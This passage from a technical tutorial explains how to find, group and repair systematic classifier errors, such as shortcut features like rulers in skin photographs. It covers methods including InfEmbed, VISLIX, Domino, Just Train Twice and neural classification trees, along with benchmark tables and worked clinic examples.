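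A test of this method used a network that classified faces as old or young, with training data altered to strengthen the link between being old and being male. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors. The method finds only one direction per class. If rulers and ink marks both caused false positives, it might find only the more prominent fault.

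### Grouping errors by their source in the training data

Errors that look alike can have different causes, and errors with the same cause can look different. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, wanted slices in which the answers are "wrong for the same reason". Their method, InfEmbed, defines the reason by the training examples behind an answer. It estimates how the loss on a test example z would change if someone removed a training example z′ and trained the model again:

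I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L is the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss changes with small changes in the network's parameters. H is a matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient itself changes. Repeating the calculation for every training example gives each test example a long list of influences. The program compresses each list into about 100 numbers and groups the test examples with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each one to the nearest of a chosen number of centres.

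InfEmbed also tends to keep the error groups apart, although nobody instructs it to. If only the network's last layer counts, the similarity of two examples is roughly

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′]

The label y is written as (1, 0) for disease and (0, 1) for health, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and x is the network's internal representation of the example. For the healthy photograph with a 90% probability of disease, y − p is (−0.9, 0.9), and for the diseased photograph with a 10% probability, it is (0.9, −0.9). The first bracket is +1.62 for two of these false positives and −1.62 for a false positive and a false negative, although all these errors have the same loss.

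The method also lists a slice's "opponents", the training examples that raise its loss the most. On ImageNet, one slice contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. Its opponents all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake.

### False positives and misses of object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. The usual rule counts a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. A box that covers only a small part of a car therefore produces two errors, a false positive for the badly placed box and a false negative for the car.

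*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) clusters false positives and false negatives together. For each error, it computes one embedding of the boxed region and another of an area twice that size, because the surroundings may explain the mistake. It joins the two embeddings, reduces the result to ten numbers, and looks for dense clusters, leaving out isolated errors. It then adds nearby true positives to each cluster to form a slice whose precision and recall can be calculated. If a slice has low precision but high recall, most of its errors are false positives.

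Two language models then explain each error. One takes the image as input and answers questions about it, and the other asks up to ten follow-up questions and writes a summary. In one example, a car detector drew a box around three barrels, and the wider view showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar. Each explanation is a hypothesis that users can test by describing a new slice in words and checking the detector's performance on it.

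### How well do these methods find known slices?

Nobody knows all the slices in an ordinary dataset, so Eyuboglu's team created 1,235 test cases with known slices. Each has a trained model and a dataset in which the team made a subclass rare, linked the label to another property, or gave a subclass more wrong labels. Most cases use ordinary photographs, and the rest use chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

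Later papers use the same benchmark. They report how many of the ten examples ranked highest in a discovered slice belong to the known one:

| Source of the figures | Method | Linked property | Rare subclass | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, photographs | Domino | 45% | 40% | 60% |
| | InfEmbed | 55% | 65% | 67% |
| Yu and colleagues | Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| | Manifold compactness | 47% | 61% | 61% |

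Both newer methods do better than Domino, but the table isn't enough to tell which of the two is better, because Domino's figures differ by 8 to 13 points between the papers. On a second benchmark, with artificial images, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted faults, compared with 85% for the next-best method. But 15% of the faults InfEmbed reported were false discoveries, compared with 7% for the other method.

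For shortcuts, a much simpler method can be enough. Eyuboglu and colleagues included a baseline that returns the cells of the confusion matrix, and it beat Domino for linked properties in photographs. The clinic example shows why this can happen. The slice that contradicts the ruler shortcut consists of healthy photographs with a ruler and diseased ones without. All 450 of the clinic's errors are in this slice, so inspecting either error group would reveal it without clustering.

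Eyuboglu's team also warns that such tools may give developers a false sense of security, because the tools can miss faults in a model.

### A coherent slice may not name the cause

These benchmarks test whether a method finds the right examples, not whether people can use them to work out what went wrong. Suppose doctors in the clinic use rulers most often on forearms. Half of the 380 false positives show a forearm, compared with a fifth of the 9,120 true negatives, so the false-positive rate is 9.4% for forearms and 2.5% for other body parts. "Forearms" is a coherent slice with a high error rate, but the forearm has no effect on the score. We can see this by looking separately at images with and without a ruler, because within each group the false-positive rate is the same for every body part.

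Jain and colleagues found a slice like this in the chest X-rays that Oakden-Rayner's team also used. Among images without fluid around the lungs, 38% were taken from front to back, but these made up 55% of the false positives. Calculated from the published figures, the false-positive rate is about 18% for front-to-back images and 9% for the others. The network might have used the position as a cue. But hospitals take the other kind of image, which is clearer, only if the patient is well enough to stand, so blur or other signs of illness could also explain the difference.

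InfEmbed's opponents don't identify the cause either. In one test, Wang and colleagues added an artificial mark to every training X-ray from one age group, and the trained network often failed on unmarked test images from that group. About 80% of the worst slice's opponents were training images with the mark. But every training image from that age group had it, so the team couldn't tell from the opponents alone whether the mark or something else about the group caused the errors. The team acknowledges that users still have to work out which feature is responsible. They could test a feature by editing it, for example by erasing the mark.

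### Matching the repair to the fault

Different faults need different repairs, and most repairs can create new errors in another group:

| Finding | Repair | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| False positives caused by a shortcut | Train on negatives that contain the shortcut | Misses among positives that depended on it |
| Misses without a usable cue | Add positives of the missed kind, or a new measurement | False positives that resemble the new examples |
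| Misses with a weak cue | Lower the threshold, or add faint positives | More false positives |
| Misses with an opposing cue | Train on positives that contain the opposing cue | False positives that this cue used to prevent |
| Wrong labels | Correct the labels and count again | Old and new results are no longer comparable |

Relabelling should come before any retraining. InfEmbed found a slice of 139 news articles of which the model classified only 3% correctly. Nearly all were labelled "science and technology", but the model labelled most of them "business". The articles were about companies such as Google and Intel, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the labels were wrong. Retraining on more examples labelled the same way would have taught the model a doubtful distinction.

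Counterexamples make a shortcut less useful for predicting the label, as Dixon's harmless passages did for the word "gay". To make rulers as common in healthy photographs as in diseased ones, the clinic could paste rulers into 2,470 of the healthy photographs that have none, or collect about 3,530 new healthy photographs with rulers. Pasting is easier, but the rulers must look real. Otherwise the model may learn to ignore pasted rulers and still rely on real ones.

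Jain and colleagues tried using generated images as extra training examples for the cases a network missed. Using their method, they had found that the network often misclassified white cats on grass. They generated 100 images per class from captions describing the hard cases and retrained the network's last layer. This improved accuracy on real images of hard cases more than generic generated images did. On easy cases, the targeted images were no better than generic ones.

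Retraining only the last layer can also reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) cites earlier work in which this performed as well as a method that needs a group label for every training example. The retraining used held-out data balanced across the groups, so someone still had to know which groups mattered.

### Training harder on the errors

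Another approach doesn't require anyone to identify the cause of each error. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a first model for a limited time and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model on all the data, repeating each of those errors λ times. The second model minimises

λ × (total loss on the first model's errors) + (total loss on all other examples)

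The first training run has to stop early, before the network memorises the data and leaves no errors to repeat.

They tested the method on four datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, someone has pasted waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, and 95% of the training birds have the matching background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. The other two are MultiNLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate, and CivilComments, a set of online comments. The "worst group" is the combination of label and shortcut on which a model is least accurate:

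| Dataset | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Just Train Twice: average | Just Train Twice: worst group | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% | 88.0% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 67.9% | 78.6% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% | 57.4% | 91.1% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

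Group DRO uses the group label of every training example to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group. Just Train Twice doesn't use these group labels for training, but it closes about three-quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

Improving accuracy on a small group can cause many more errors elsewhere. CelebA has 19,962 test images, so the drop in average accuracy means about 1,500 additional errors. If blond men are as rare in the test set as in the training set (0.85%), the test set has about 170 images of them, and the method classifies roughly 60 more of these correctly. The averages don't show whether the new errors are false positives or false negatives.

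The method gives both error groups the same extra weight, although they may need different amounts. If the clinic trained on its 10,000 photographs and repeated each error 20 times, the 380 healthy photographs with a ruler would count as 7,600, and the 70 photographs of missed patients as 1,400. Rulers would then appear in 45% of the healthy photographs and only 8% of the diseased ones, so the new model could learn to treat a ruler as a sign of health. Repetition would also make wrong labels more harmful. If 43 of the supposed false positives were really diseased, as in the earlier example, they would count as 860 photographs of diseased skin labelled healthy.

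Choosing λ and the stopping time therefore requires a validation set with group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than with ordinary training. But the validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 examples were enough for a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%.

Waterbirds on land, the worst group, made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the errors made by the first Waterbirds model. Replacing each error with another example from the same group hardly changed worst-group accuracy. The group seems to matter more than the particular photograph, which suggests that new examples from the same group could work as well for a repair.

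### Turning the outcome groups into classes

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses training errors to build a neural classification tree. The tree starts as an ordinary classifier. After the first round of training, it splits each class into an "easy" branch for the examples it classified correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest. With two classes, the four branches are the four outcome groups of the training data, so false positives and false negatives fall in separate branches. The network then learns to predict each example's branch and outputs the class of the highest-scoring one. It can repeat the split to make smaller groups, and it doesn't need recorded groups, even for validation.

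The method relies on errors consisting mostly of examples that contradict the shortcut. If the shortcut matches the label in a share ρ of examples, and the first model departs from the shortcut with probability ε, the share of its errors that contradict the shortcut is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For Waterbirds, with ρ = 0.95 and an assumed ε of 0.02, the formula gives 72% as the share of errors that contradict the shortcut. Among the errors that Liu's team collected on the same dataset, the share was only about 46%, calculated from their figures. About 53% were waterbirds on water, for which the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu's team suspected that the cause was class imbalance, since waterbirds make up only 23% of the training data. The formula ignores class imbalance, and Garg's team warns that severe imbalance could fill a hard branch with the wrong examples.

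In their own experiments, the hard branches did capture most of the intended groups: 74% of waterbirds on land, 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men. The new method also had a higher worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice on both datasets:

| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: worst group | Needs groups for validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.3% | 40.3% | No |
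| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.1% | 86.9% | Yes |
| Neural classification tree | 88.0% | 86.1% | No |

Separating a group doesn't guarantee that the classifier will do better on it. The team also tested the method on skin photographs in which coloured patches appear mostly beside harmless spots. The easy branch for harmless spots captured 99.7% of those with a patch, and the hard branch captured 47% of those without one. But on photographs without patches, the AUC was 0.924, compared with 0.922 for ordinary training, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

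### Comparing all four groups after a repair

Suppose the clinic succeeds in making its model ignore rulers. At the original threshold of 0.5, the results change like this:

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 430 | 400 |
| False positives | 380 | 0 |
| False negatives | 70 | 100 |
| True negatives | 9,120 | 9,500 |
| Precision | 53% | 100% |
| Recall | 86% | 80% |

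Someone who rechecked only the 380 false positives would see a perfect repair and overlook 30 new false negatives, the patients with a ruler and no sign. The clinic would need another way to find these patients, such as a new cue or a second examination.

Comparing the models at the same threshold shows what users will notice if the clinic replaces one with the other. But retraining can shift all the scores, so a threshold of 0.5 may be stricter for one model than for the other. The tester should therefore also compare the models at matched recall, choosing a threshold for each so that both find the same share of patients.

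At 80% recall, the clinic's two models give identical results, because the old model reaches that recall at a threshold of 1.5, where it also has no false positives. The models still differ only in their scores for photographs with a ruler.

At a recall of 86%, the repaired model looks much worse than the old one. It has to find 30 of the 100 patients who score zero, and 9,500 healthy people also score zero. Choosing 30% of everyone who scores zero at random would produce about 2,850 false positives, compared with the old model's 380. But if 30% of patients' photographs and 30% of healthy people's photographs had a ruler, the old model would also produce 2,850 false positives at this recall. Judging the repair fairly therefore requires a test set in which the shortcut is unrelated to the label.

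The test photographs must also be new. If the inspected errors went into the training data, the new model may have memorised them. Even if they didn't, any new model will look better on examples chosen because the old one failed on them. Suppose a fifth of a model's 380 false positives depend on chance events in training. A second model trained in the same way would classify about 76 of them correctly and make about as many mistakes elsewhere. On the old errors alone, this would look like 20% fewer errors.

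New misses are easy to overlook in a small test. Only 30 of the clinic's 10,000 photographs show a patient with a ruler and no sign, so a new random sample of 500 would contain one or two of them on average, and about 22% of such samples would contain none. A tester who expects the repair to create these misses should look for such patients specifically, starting with confirmed cases that were not in the data used for the repair.
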